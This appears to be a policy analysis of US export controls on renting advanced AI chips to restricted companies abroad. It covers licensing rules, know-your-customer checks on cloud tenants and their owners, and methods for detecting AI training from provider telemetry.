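A data center doesn't need a license under § 744.24 for computing power it provides only for a commercial recommender system. BIS defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, based on factors such as users' behavior and past purchases. Systems that suggest products in an online shop or choose the next clip in a video app would usually qualify.

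The exception does not cover a system that creates new text, images, audio, video or software, or one that incorporates a model that can create them. A Chinese shopping company would lose the exception if it used a language model to write a personal sales message next to each suggestion. A tenant that used the computing power for recommendations nine days out of ten and trained a chatbot on the tenth would also lose it, because the computing power must be used only for recommendations.

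Anyone using the exception must report to BIS the name of the restricted company, the aggregate TPP it receives and the diligence behind the claim. This gives BIS information about the large rentals it allows. The same chips can train other models, so the exception depends on someone finding out whether the tenant keeps to its stated purpose.

### How BIS decides on licenses

BIS reviews applications under § 744.24 case by case, a milder policy than its presumption of denial for applications to supply Megaspeed. Case-by-case review makes it hard for an operator to predict whether it will get a license for a particular Chinese tenant. No license exceptions are available unless BIS provides for them, so transactions above the threshold are not automatically exempt for being small or low-risk.

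BIS can also require a license by telling a company directly that certain items pose an unacceptable risk of being used in, or diverted to, a restricted data center. The company then needs a license for the transactions specified in the notice, even if its own checks found nothing wrong. This lets BIS act on intelligence it doesn't want to publish.

### Licenses for five countries

A change to another part of the EAR, § 742.6, requires a license to send covered items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. This applies regardless of the number of chips or their intended use. BIS again decides case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS can add countries to the list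 later. Legal 500 reports that BIS may also respond to governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries.

The requirement doesn't apply if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. In return, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports that identify the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity, and the date. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month, so BIS could learn of a large delivery within weeks.

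An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a license for Malaysia, but it needs a license under § 744.24 if it rents enough of the chips to Chinese companies. The table shows how the two requirements combine for shipments of new chips, excluding the recommender exception and any special notice from BIS.

| Data center | Restricted companies' access | License for the country? | License for the data center use? |
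|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | None | Yes | No |
| US company, in Malaysia | None | No, but monthly reports | No |
| US company, in Malaysia | 1,000 H100s | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Japanese company, in Japan | None | No | No |
| Japanese company, in Japan | 1,000 H100s | No | Yes |
| Any company, in Virginia | 1,000 H100s | No | No |

Holland & Knight also lists a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. National Law Review and Jones Day list only the five countries. Shipments to the Emirates may need a license either way, because the Emirates are in Country Group D:4, and Morrison Foerster says the rule restored the earlier license requirements for that group. Holland & Knight's account of a separate provision for the Emirates, including the exception, is unconfirmed.

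### Data centers inside the United States

The last row of the table shows the most obvious gap. A provider in Osaka needs a license to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company, while a provider in Virginia could rent the same company 10,000 without needing one under § 744.24. National Law Review bases this reading on the wording of the section, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. Note 3 also refers to a "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to data centers outside the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also describes the control as applying to chips at non-US data centers.

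In its announcement, BIS mentions rentals through third countries but gives no reason for leaving out domestic ones. One possible defense is that BIS may have lacked the legal authority to include them. Many lawyers already doubt that it has the authority to regulate rentals abroad, and without the Remote Access Security Act, its case for regulating domestic ones would have been even weaker.

A practical defense is that US investigators can reach a provider in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. They can demand its records, and other US rules still apply if they find that a tenant is working on weapons. But none of this restricts a Chinese company that openly rents computing power for an ordinary commercial model, the kind of customer § 744.24 restricts abroad.

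### Splitting a rental between providers

A restricted company might also stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals among unrelated data centers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of three providers, it would have 2,100, but no provider would exceed the threshold unless the sites counted as linked. BIS could argue that they were linked if the company connected them to train one model. That would be harder to argue if the company used each site for separate experiments or to answer its users' questions, because the sites wouldn't need to work together.

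Spreading rentals this way is feasible for a startup but would be very difficult for the Chinese industry as a whole. Renting 1 million H100 equivalents without crossing the threshold would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centers, each providing almost the maximum. Providers would also have to notice if two tenants with different names belonged to the same group, because their use at one site counts together even if the provider doesn't know who owns them.

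## How can a provider find out who its customer is?

A provider learns a customer's name when the customer opens an account or signs a contract, but finding out who owns the customer takes more work. The standard method is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which covers who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Chip suppliers now depend on these checks too, because under the November 2026 rule they are expected to be able to show BIS how a foreign data center screens its tenants.

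Banks use know-your-customer checks to catch money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to run similar checks for the largest AI projects. It also lists what a provider might ask.

### The steps of a check

The provider first asks the prospective customer for its registered name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and compares the answers with a government registry. This exposes a company that doesn't exist, but a company registered last month passes.

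The provider next traces the beneficial owners. Egan and Heim follow US banking rules in defining a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider records each owner's name and aliases, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. If five people own 20 percent each, none reaches 25 percent, so the provider has to find out who runs the company.

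The provider then compares all the names with government lists, mainly the Entity List and the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned people and companies. Finding no match proves little, because the headquarters test also covers companies that aren't on any list.

A listed company's subsidiaries may also be missing from the lists. BIS tried to address this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule. The rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own 50 percent or more, separately or together, according to a client alert from the law firm MassPoint (2025). If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 20 percent, the firm would be subject to the stricter of the two owners' restrictions. But BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foreign Tech Availability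 Rules*, a page that tracks federal documents, gives 10 January 2027 as the new end of the suspension. Until then, a provider can't assume that a subsidiary is restricted just because its parent is listed.

The provider also asks what the customer wants the chips for and whether it will sublet them. It can record the answers, but Egan and Heim concede that it will often struggle to verify them. Vague answers can still be informative. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to treat a buyer's reluctance to discuss the end use as a red flag. In separate guidance on advanced chips, it also lists a buyer with no history of receiving such chips. Both front companies and honest startups fit that description, so it is a reason to ask more questions, not to refuse.

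These answers can go out of date when a tenant gets a new owner or doubles its order, so the provider has to repeat the check during the contract. Egan and Heim also recommend that it watch for use that doesn't match the stated purpose, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer that said it would only run finished models.

Finally, the provider keeps records, including those of customers it turned away, and reports some of them to the government. If the provider has no duty to report, even a perfect identity check may have no effect, as the Malaysian rental of 2024 and 2025 showed.

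### Following one ownership chain

Suppose an AI developer in Hangzhou wants 800 H100s, just over the November 2026 threshold. The developer is not on any US list. It owns all of a subsidiary in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a company in Kuala Lumpur. A Malaysian director owns the other 40 percent. The Kuala Lumpur company rents the chips from a reseller, which rents them from a data center in Osaka. The table shows how someone could trace the chain from the data center back to the developer.

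| Link | What reveals it | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Data center to reseller | The rental contract | The data center |
| Reseller to Kuala Lumpur company | A question to the reseller about its own customers | The reseller |
| Kuala Lumpur company to Singapore subsidiary | The Malaysian registry's list of shareholders | The registry, and the reseller if it kept a copy |
| Singapore subsidiary to Hangzhou developer | The Singaporean registry's list of shareholders | The registry |
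| Developer as ultimate parent, headquartered in Hangzhou | The developer's own ownership records and accounts | The developer and the Chinese registry |

If the data center checks only the company that signed its contract, a reseller, it finds nothing wrong. If the reseller checks its customer and the customer's immediate parent, it finds that the parent is in Singapore, which is not a D:5 country. Someone has to trace the ownership to the ultimate parent and report the result to the data center in Osaka. The chip supplier also needs the result, but it has no contract with anyone beyond the data center.

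Each company could do a reasonable check of its own customer without anyone learning that the Hangzhou developer will use the chips. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes who signs the contract from who ultimately benefits from the computing.

The banking definition of a beneficial owner can also point to the wrong person. The Malaysian director owns 40 percent of the Kuala Lumpur company, so his name goes on the form. Suppose the developer's founder owns 30 percent of the developer. If the reseller multiplies the shares along the chain, the founder's stake in the Kuala Lumpur company is:

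0.30 × 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.18

The founder's 18 percent stake is below the 25 percent threshold, so the reseller would identify him only if it noticed that he exercises substantial control. If it doesn't, its file will have a correct passport number for a Malaysian citizen but won't mention Hangzhou. Banks look for individuals because their checks are meant to catch money launderers. The headquarters test depends on companies, so a provider has to record every parent company in the ownership chain as well as the individuals at the end of it.

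The result of a check may also depend on when it is done. If the Singapore subsidiary bought its 60 percent six months after the rental began, an honest and complete check at the start would have found a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners. The provider would learn of the change only if it repeated the check or if the contract required the tenant to report the sale.

The chain of ownership is easy to follow because it consists of shareholdings listed in registries. But some offshore registries don't publish shareholders, and in those cases the provider has to ask the customer for documents and decide whether to believe them.

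### A threshold for the largest projects

Egan and Heim wanted to spare most customers these questions, so they proposed full checks only for customers whose total number of computing operations exceeds a threshold. They suggested initially setting it at the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a company near the threshold could afford the paperwork.

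A provider can estimate this total from its bills. An H100 at peak speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour on 16-bit numbers. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, a customer would reach it after about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 117 days on 1,000 chips. Real workloads run below peak speed, so the estimate will be too high. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which this customer would reach after 58 and 94 days. The provider would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the check.

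A provider could discover on day 117 that it should have checked a customer on day one. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare, because a customer that wants thousands of scarce chips has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. They also expected most customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it.

That expectation probably no longer holds. Egan and Heim cite a doubling of training requirements every six to twelve months, which is an 8- to 64-fold increase over three years. A threshold fixed in 2023 would by now cover many more companies. They anticipated this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, but raising it would also exempt more of the models they were worried about.

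Egan and Heim's threshold also serves a different purpose from BIS's. They wanted the government to learn who was building the most powerful models, and they advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers. Under their proposal, companies on the Entity List would need a license above the threshold, and officials could add narrower restrictions once they knew more. The November 2026 rule counts the combined access of all restricted companies at a data center, so a provider can't ignore small customers. Much of Egan and Heim's case that the checks would be cheap depends on providers not having to examine those customers.

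### The proposed rule for US clouds

The Commerce Department proposed a much broader scheme in January 2024. US companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of foreigners who opened or kept accounts, and report certain large AI training runs by foreign customers. The scheme began as a measure against foreign hackers who used American cloud accounts, when President Trump signed an executive order in January 2021 telling the department to propose identity checks. The proposal, as republished by Justia (2024), also relied on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

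Each provider would write its own customer identification program to suit its business and risks, but the government would set minimum contents. According to a summary in the National Law Review, these include collecting identifying information about foreign account holders and their beneficial owners. The Department of Commerce defined a beneficial owner using the same test as the banking rules, which is 25 percent ownership or substantial control.

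A provider has to know which customers are foreign to apply a rule about foreigners. According to another article in the National Law Review, the proposal would require providers to assume that every potential customer is foreign until they have collected and assessed the customer's details. An American student renting one chip for an afternoon would have to prove that she was American. This is a serious objection on grounds of privacy and cost, but a size threshold would answer most of it. Egan and Heim suggested such a compromise in 2023, with a light check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for the largest users.

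The law firm memo *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* adds that many providers would have to collect more customer information than they already did. They could also lose business to foreign providers that asked fewer questions. Supporters could reply that a large tenant can't easily move work that runs on thousands of chips. A small tenant can move its work easily, though, and the proposal covered both.

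The comment period ran until 29 April 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. No final rule is publicly known. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed much of the basis for the reports on AI training, but the instruction to require identity checks came from an earlier order by Trump.

A final version of the proposal would still be useful for export controls because it would apply to US providers' data centers in the United States, which the November 2026 rule leaves out. A provider in Virginia would have to find out that its tenant belonged to a company in Shenzhen. The provider could then keep renting to that tenant, since the proposal mainly concerned identification and would not by itself have prohibited the rental. The rule would not cover a Japanese company's data center in Osaka unless that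 company resold a US provider's services.

### Approving the data center in advance

In October 2024, BIS created the data center validated end-user program, under which the government examined the operator before the chips arrived. An approved operator could receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. The program was open to data centers in countries where exporters needed a license for AI chips, except D:5 countries.

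Under the rule (Federal Register, 2024), an applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and describe its dealings with companies on US restricted lists. It also had to explain how it controlled access by staff and tenants, and how much computing power each use required. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments reviewed the application and considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe use.

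Approval came with conditions, which could include a cap on the computing power that the operator provided to companies or countries of concern. The operator had to report twice a year what chips it had, how it was using them, and who its customers were. US officials could inspect its records on site, and BIS could suspend or revoke the approval.

This design had two advantages over a check at the time of sale for finding concealed customers. BIS would receive customer lists from many data centers and could compare them, which no single operator can do. The reports would also continue after the chips were installed, so a new tenant would appear in them within about six months. But the lists would be only as accurate as the operators' own checks. An operator that believed its tenant was a Malaysian software firm would report it as one, and an inspector who compared the invoices with the list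 might find no discrepancy.

The program also required much more of officials' time than a form that a supplier keeps on file. BIS expected ten applications under the rule. Officials could examine ten operators closely, but by 2026 the chips were in far more data centers than that, and many small operators could not have prepared such an application.

BIS revised the program in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. An August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile includes a condition that the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries have no ties to foreign military or military-intelligence users. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that new baseline security obligations were to begin on 15 January 2026, but by then BIS had announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

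Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) both report that the November 2026 rule removed the program. Operators may still face similar conditions in individual licenses. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described the administration as already applying many of the Diffusion Rule's customer checks "on a bilateral or case-specific basis". BIS can adapt such conditions to each deal, but an operator can't read them in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether two operators have to meet the same standard.

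### When the operator is in China

A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security lets exporters seek case-by-case review of licenses to send chips up to about the level of the H200 to China and Macau, where customer checks are hardest to verify. Many Chinese customers are acceptable under the rule, so the recipient is supposed to check its customers and keep out only certain users, including military and intelligence users and companies on the Entity List.

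The exporter must get a description of the recipient's KYC procedures and send it to BIS. If the recipient rents out infrastructure, the exporter must also list the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS sees these names before it decides on the license. Group D:5 includes more countries than this, so the exporter need not list a customer in Myanmar.

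Two further conditions cover models that customers train on the chips. A recipient that rents out the chips may not transfer these models' weights to a user the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give the prohibited users remote access to the models. Without the second condition, a military institute that couldn't rent the chips could use a model that another customer had trained on them.

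BIS requires stronger proof about the chips than about the customers. An independent US laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample of each shipment and certify its performance. For information about the customers, the exporter relies on the Chinese company that wants the chips. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but inspections in China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. The list of intended users is also a forecast, made before the data center has the chips. The conditions probably deter an exporter from supplying a data center with obvious military customers, but they are much weaker against a recipient that leaves a name off the list.

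The table compares the four designs. None of them depends on reading a tenant's data.

| Design | Who checks | Whose names reach the US government | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Providers, for customers above a threshold | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Proposal |
| Cloud identification rule, January 2024 | US providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers that train certain large models | Proposed; no final rule publicly known |
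| Validated end-user program, October 2024 | The operator, after government approval | All customers, twice a year | Removed in November 2026 |
| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | The recipient in China or Macau | Intended remote users linked to eight places | Took effect on 15 January 2026 |

### Resellers

A reseller has a commercial reason not to name its customers, because the provider could approach them directly and offer a lower price. The customers may also have asked for confidentiality, as Datasection says its end customer did.

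Under the January 2024 proposal, US providers would have had to make sure their foreign resellers ran adequate identification programs, and drop those that didn't. Providers would have been responsible for checks they didn't carry out, which would have given them a reason to choose resellers carefully. Had the rule applied to the Chinese tenders of 2023 and 2024, AWS could have been responsible for whether Yunda Technology identified Shenzhen University. The reseller would still have held the customer's identification records, though, and if two resellers stood between the provider and the user, the provider would have had to trust one reseller's account of the other's checks.

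The reseller could instead send its customers' names to the government or an independent auditor, who would tell the provider only whether each customer was acceptable. This would protect the reseller's business and let one party see the whole chain. None of the four designs includes such an arrangement for resellers in general, although an approved data center under the 2024 program sent its customer list directly to BIS.

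The November 2026 rule also puts pressure on resellers, because a data center can lose its next shipment of chips if a reseller won't answer its questions. A large data center can replace such a reseller, but a small one that gets most of its revenue from a single intermediary will find that harder.

### Customers who use several providers

Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Customers responded by splitting deposits across days and banks, a practice called structuring, and the government made it a crime. Egan and Heim expected customers to do the same with computing power, dividing a large project into parts that each fall below the threshold.

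Fraud teams at cloud providers already look for people who open several accounts with the same provider. Finding customers who spread their accounts across providers requires comparing customer lists, which cloud companies don't want to show to competitors. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find out which entries appear on both of their lists without revealing the rest. If one provider has 10,000 customers, another has 8,000 and they share 40, each can identify only those 40 on the other's list.

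Sharing information makes good checks more useful but doesn't replace them, because it finds only entries that match. In the example above, the Kuala Lumpur company might rent from one provider while a sister company in Bangkok rents from another. Comparing customers' names wouldn't connect the two. The providers would have to compare owners, which would work only if both had traced the ownership back to Hangzhou and recorded the developer in the same way.

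US antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, is another obstacle. Egan and Heim point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They recommend similar guidance for computing power, and consider legislation as an alternative.

### Privacy and cost

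Egan and Heim emphasize that a provider can do all this without looking at a customer's code or data, because its billing records already show how many chips the customer uses. This addresses concerns about trade secrets, but not the privacy concerns of owners and directors, whose home addresses and passport numbers would be kept by every cloud company they dealt with. Anyone who stole these records could use the information for years. Providers could reduce the risk by checking the documents once and storing only the result, but investigators would then have less to examine.

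Providers that rely on some of these warning signs also risk treating people as suspects because of where they come from. Egan and Heim's possible factors include a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, and internet addresses in such a country. Many legitimate companies have both. The signs also miss some important cases. Egan and Heim mention large flows of data to or from a country of concern, but the engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia would have produced little of that traffic. Providers would do better to use signs like these to choose which customers to examine further than to decide whom to refuse.

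Customer checks can be expensive for banks. Financial institutions spent about $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. But cloud companies have far fewer customers to examine closely, and for a large rental, a check costs little compared with the revenue. If a provider charged $2 per chip per hour, 800 H100s would bring in about $14 million a year, and a $50,000 investigation of the tenant would cost less than half a percent of that.

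A small provider with hundreds of small tenants can't spend $50,000 on checking each one, and it may have no compliance staff. But under a rule that adds tenants' use together, it still needs to know which of them are restricted companies. It could, for example, limit customers that haven't completed a full check to a small combined share of its chips. As long as that share stays well below 12 million TPP, mistakes about small tenants can't by themselves take the provider over the threshold.

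A standard questionnaire would also help, because a data center that buys from three suppliers may otherwise have to answer three different sets of questions. BIS already has one, shown in CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, as part of the reporting requirements for certain chip designers. That form is explicitly not meant to be an exhaustive list of what to check, but providers might treat a similar form for tenants as exhaustive and ask nothing further.

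### What banks learned about shell companies

Banks have had legal duties, regulators and large compliance departments for decades, yet some customers still hide behind shell companies, which exist on paper but do little or no business. This is the best evidence that checks on customers who rent computing power won't find every concealed owner.

The banks' experience also suggests that rules without penalties achieve little. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on the subject, between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, other banks began to report far more transactions, and customers became more evasive. A first large penalty against a data center would probably have both effects.

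In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that shell companies would become less useful once companies had to report their beneficial owners to the US Treasury, a requirement due to start in January 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Even without this exemption, a US register would have revealed little about a company in Kuala Lumpur that did no business in America. Egan and Heim also noted that other countries were adopting similar requirements, which would help more with chains like the one to Hangzhou.

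Company registers record the ownership that companies report. If a local director holds all the shares in his own name but follows instructions from someone else, the register shows a local owner. An investigator then has to look for signs of control, such as who negotiated the contract, who pays the bills and who can replace the director. Some of this information is in the provider's own files, but a standard identity check doesn't cover it.

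This kind of investigation is more practical for computing power than for banking because there are few very large tenants. An official could visit every company that rents 10,000 chips, while a bank has too many customers making $10,000 deposits to visit them all. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could spot-check the companies that rent the most.

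## Can a provider tell what a customer is running?

Checking a tenant's identity doesn't tell a provider what the tenant will do with the chips, but billing records and technical measurements offer some evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers use this evidence to check what their largest customers say they are doing. The proposal combines compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a tenant did, with workload classification, which infers what kind of computation it was from outside signals, without reading the tenant's data.

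### What a provider already records

Billing records are the most reliable evidence. A provider charges for chips by the hour or reserves them for months, so it must know which chips a tenant had, how many at once and for how long. The provider creates these records itself, and Heim and colleagues consider them very hard for a tenant to falsify. The reservation also shows how the chips are connected. A tenant that pays for 5,000 chips on one fast network probably wants them to work together, which is less clear if the tenant rents 50 separate servers.

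Providers also measure power use, which helps them find faults. High power use shows that chips are busy, but power use doesn't rise in proportion to the number of calculations they perform.

Network switches count the data that machines send each other. Chips working on the same training job exchange data with each other, but generally not with chips on other jobs. *LLMPrism* (2025) uses this pattern to diagnose slow training jobs. It reports that a provider of training services may see only which machines each tenant rents, but can work out which chips belong to the same job from about a minute of network traffic. The switches miss traffic between chips inside one machine, so the method also uses the provider's knowledge of how the cluster is wired.

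Storage traffic can also suggest that a customer is training a model. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, in case a machine fails. On the 504-chip cluster described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), checkpoints travel over a storage network that is separate from the one connecting the chips. Whoever runs the storage can see large files arriving at intervals without opening them.

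Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers often already collected technical data of this kind to improve their services. A cluster's administrative records contain much less. *OmniPilot* (2026) searched the scheduling records of 500,000 jobs and could identify only 903 as likely to be serving a language model. The records showed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model was running. Users' job scripts might have revealed more, but the researchers left them unread for privacy reasons.

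### An upper limit on training

A provider can use its records to calculate the most computation that a tenant could have put into training:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose a tenant rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. At full utilization on 16-bit numbers, the total is:

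2,000 × 9.895 × 10¹⁴ × 1 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵

At a more realistic 40 percent utilization, the total is about 6.2 × 10²⁴. This is a better estimate of what the tenant did, but a provider that wants to rule something out needs the total at full utilization. It also has to allow for 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast, which raises the limit to 3.1 × 10²⁵.

That is low enough to rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report, but not a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. This tenant has 4.3 million. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. But by the formula above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so about 38,000 would be enough.

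The limit covers everything the tenant did on the chips, including failed experiments and serving users. Network records can lower the limit for a single job. If the 2,000 chips worked as four groups of 500 that never exchanged data, the largest job could have used at most a quarter of the total, or about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. But the calculation leaves out any chips the tenant rents from other providers.

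### How training differs from serving a model

In training, a model first processes a batch of examples (the forward pass). The backward pass then calculates how to change each weight to reduce the errors, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chips update the weights and start on the next batch. Running a finished model (inference) needs only the forward pass.

The chips in a large training run usually use a lot of power while they calculate at the same time, then less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second that is visible in the power use of a whole data center. Inference has no steady cycle like this, because users' requests arrive irregularly and the mix of work keeps changing.

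Training and inference also produce different network traffic. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), training produces several medium-to-large flows of data at once, while inference involves small and medium-sized messages that have to arrive quickly. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) measured traffic on four servers with eight H100s each and also found much larger transfers in training, because the chips have to share their weight updates.

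Other work can also have a regular rhythm. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a shared research cluster, found periodic chip-to-chip traffic in two jobs, one from neuroscience and one from psychology. A classifier that relied on rhythm alone might flag such jobs whether or not they were training a model.

A bigger problem is that modern training increasingly includes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt many tasks, and developers train it on the scored results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300 chips, with between 3.9 and 5.4 chips doing inference for each chip that was training. So 80 to 84 percent of the chips were doing the kind of work that serving a model involves. This stage also took more than twice as many chip-hours as the initial training on general data,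 which used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days.

A classifier that examined these chips one at a time would correctly label most of them as inference but miss that they are part of a training run. The provider would do better to look at the whole group, since the inference chips have to send their results to the training chips and receive updated weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

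### What experiments have achieved

When Heim and colleagues made their proposal, the best evidence came from research clusters. Classifiers trained on a public MIT dataset of technical records from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips could tell ten model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would do as well in commercial clouds, because researchers had mostly run the labeled jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. They also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report its findings to a regulator.

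Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a broader test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips provide by default, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. The test covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video processing, physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

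The researchers' classifier was 98.2 percent accurate at judging whether a chip was training, based on 30 seconds of readings. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. Accuracy was almost as high with five seconds of readings. The classifier also reached at least 99 percent on each type of chip when that type was left out of its training data, so a provider might not have to train a new classifier for every generation of hardware.

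These results are good, but they come from small jobs. The whole experiment took about 117 chip-hours, an average of five minutes per run, on machines with at most eight chips. A large training run may be easier to recognize, since Rahman and Tajdari had more success with several chips than with one, but they did not test clusters of thousands of chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 language models, in both training and inference, and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The weight update in training was especially easy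 to recognize because it depends mainly on memory speed and draws less power than the other steps.

An outside probe doesn't depend on software that the tenant or operator controls. But an inspector would need physical access to install it and would have to protect it from tampering, which is a lot of work for thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one H200, so their results may not hold for other hardware.

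A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one, and their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. But a day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that never trained anything would still set off about three alarms a day unless the inspector combined the readings over a longer time.

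All of the data came from a computer model of a data center in which one job uses 90 percent of the computing power. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so another load with a similar cycle would trigger it. It still needs testing with a real meter at a real site.

All three teams also tested detection against tenants or operators who disguise their training. Disguise makes detection less reliable, but it usually slows the training or takes extra computing power. Classifiers improve when they are trained on disguised examples.

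### When a tenant leases the whole cluster

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system or hardware. This is true of an ordinary cloud account, but not of a tenant that rents bare machines and installs its own operating system, because the chips' readings then pass through software the tenant controls. Contracts vary, but the table shows what a provider can typically see.

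| Form of rental | What the provider can typically see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines in a large cloud | Chip-hours, readings from the chips, power, network traffic and storage volumes | Code and data |
| Bare machines on the provider's network | Chip-hours, power, traffic between machines, and storage volumes if it runs the storage | Also readings from the chips and traffic inside each machine |
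| Whole cluster, with the tenant running the network and storage | Number of chips in the contract, total power, traffic to and from the site | Also traffic between machines and storage volumes |
| Colocation | Power for each cabinet, traffic to and from the site | Also, in some cases, how many chips there are and of what type |

Providers tend to see the least of what their largest tenants are running. If a tenant as large as INF Tech in Jakarta runs its own software and network, the provider may be able to measure little more than power consumption, unless the chips can produce signed reports about their use.

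A whole-cluster lease makes some things simpler. The provider knows the number of chips from the contract, so it can still calculate the upper limit on training. A building-level meter also works best in this situation, because the power readings come from one tenant instead of hundreds.

Detection also depends on the provider's willingness to look. Heim and colleagues worry about collusion where a provider and an AI developer are the same company or close partners. A government can check some of what such an operator tells it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A thousand H100s in eight-chip servers use roughly 1.25 megawatts before cooling. If a site declared that many chips and drew 5 megawatts,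 officials would have good reason to ask about the difference, although they could not learn anything about the tenants from these figures.

### Why a small error rate produces many false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10,000 tenants, and 20 of them are training large models after declaring that they would only run finished ones. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95 percent of such cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,980 tenants. It would flag 19 of the 20 violators and about 100 other tenants, so only about 16 percent of the flagged tenants (19 out of 119) are breaking their declarations.

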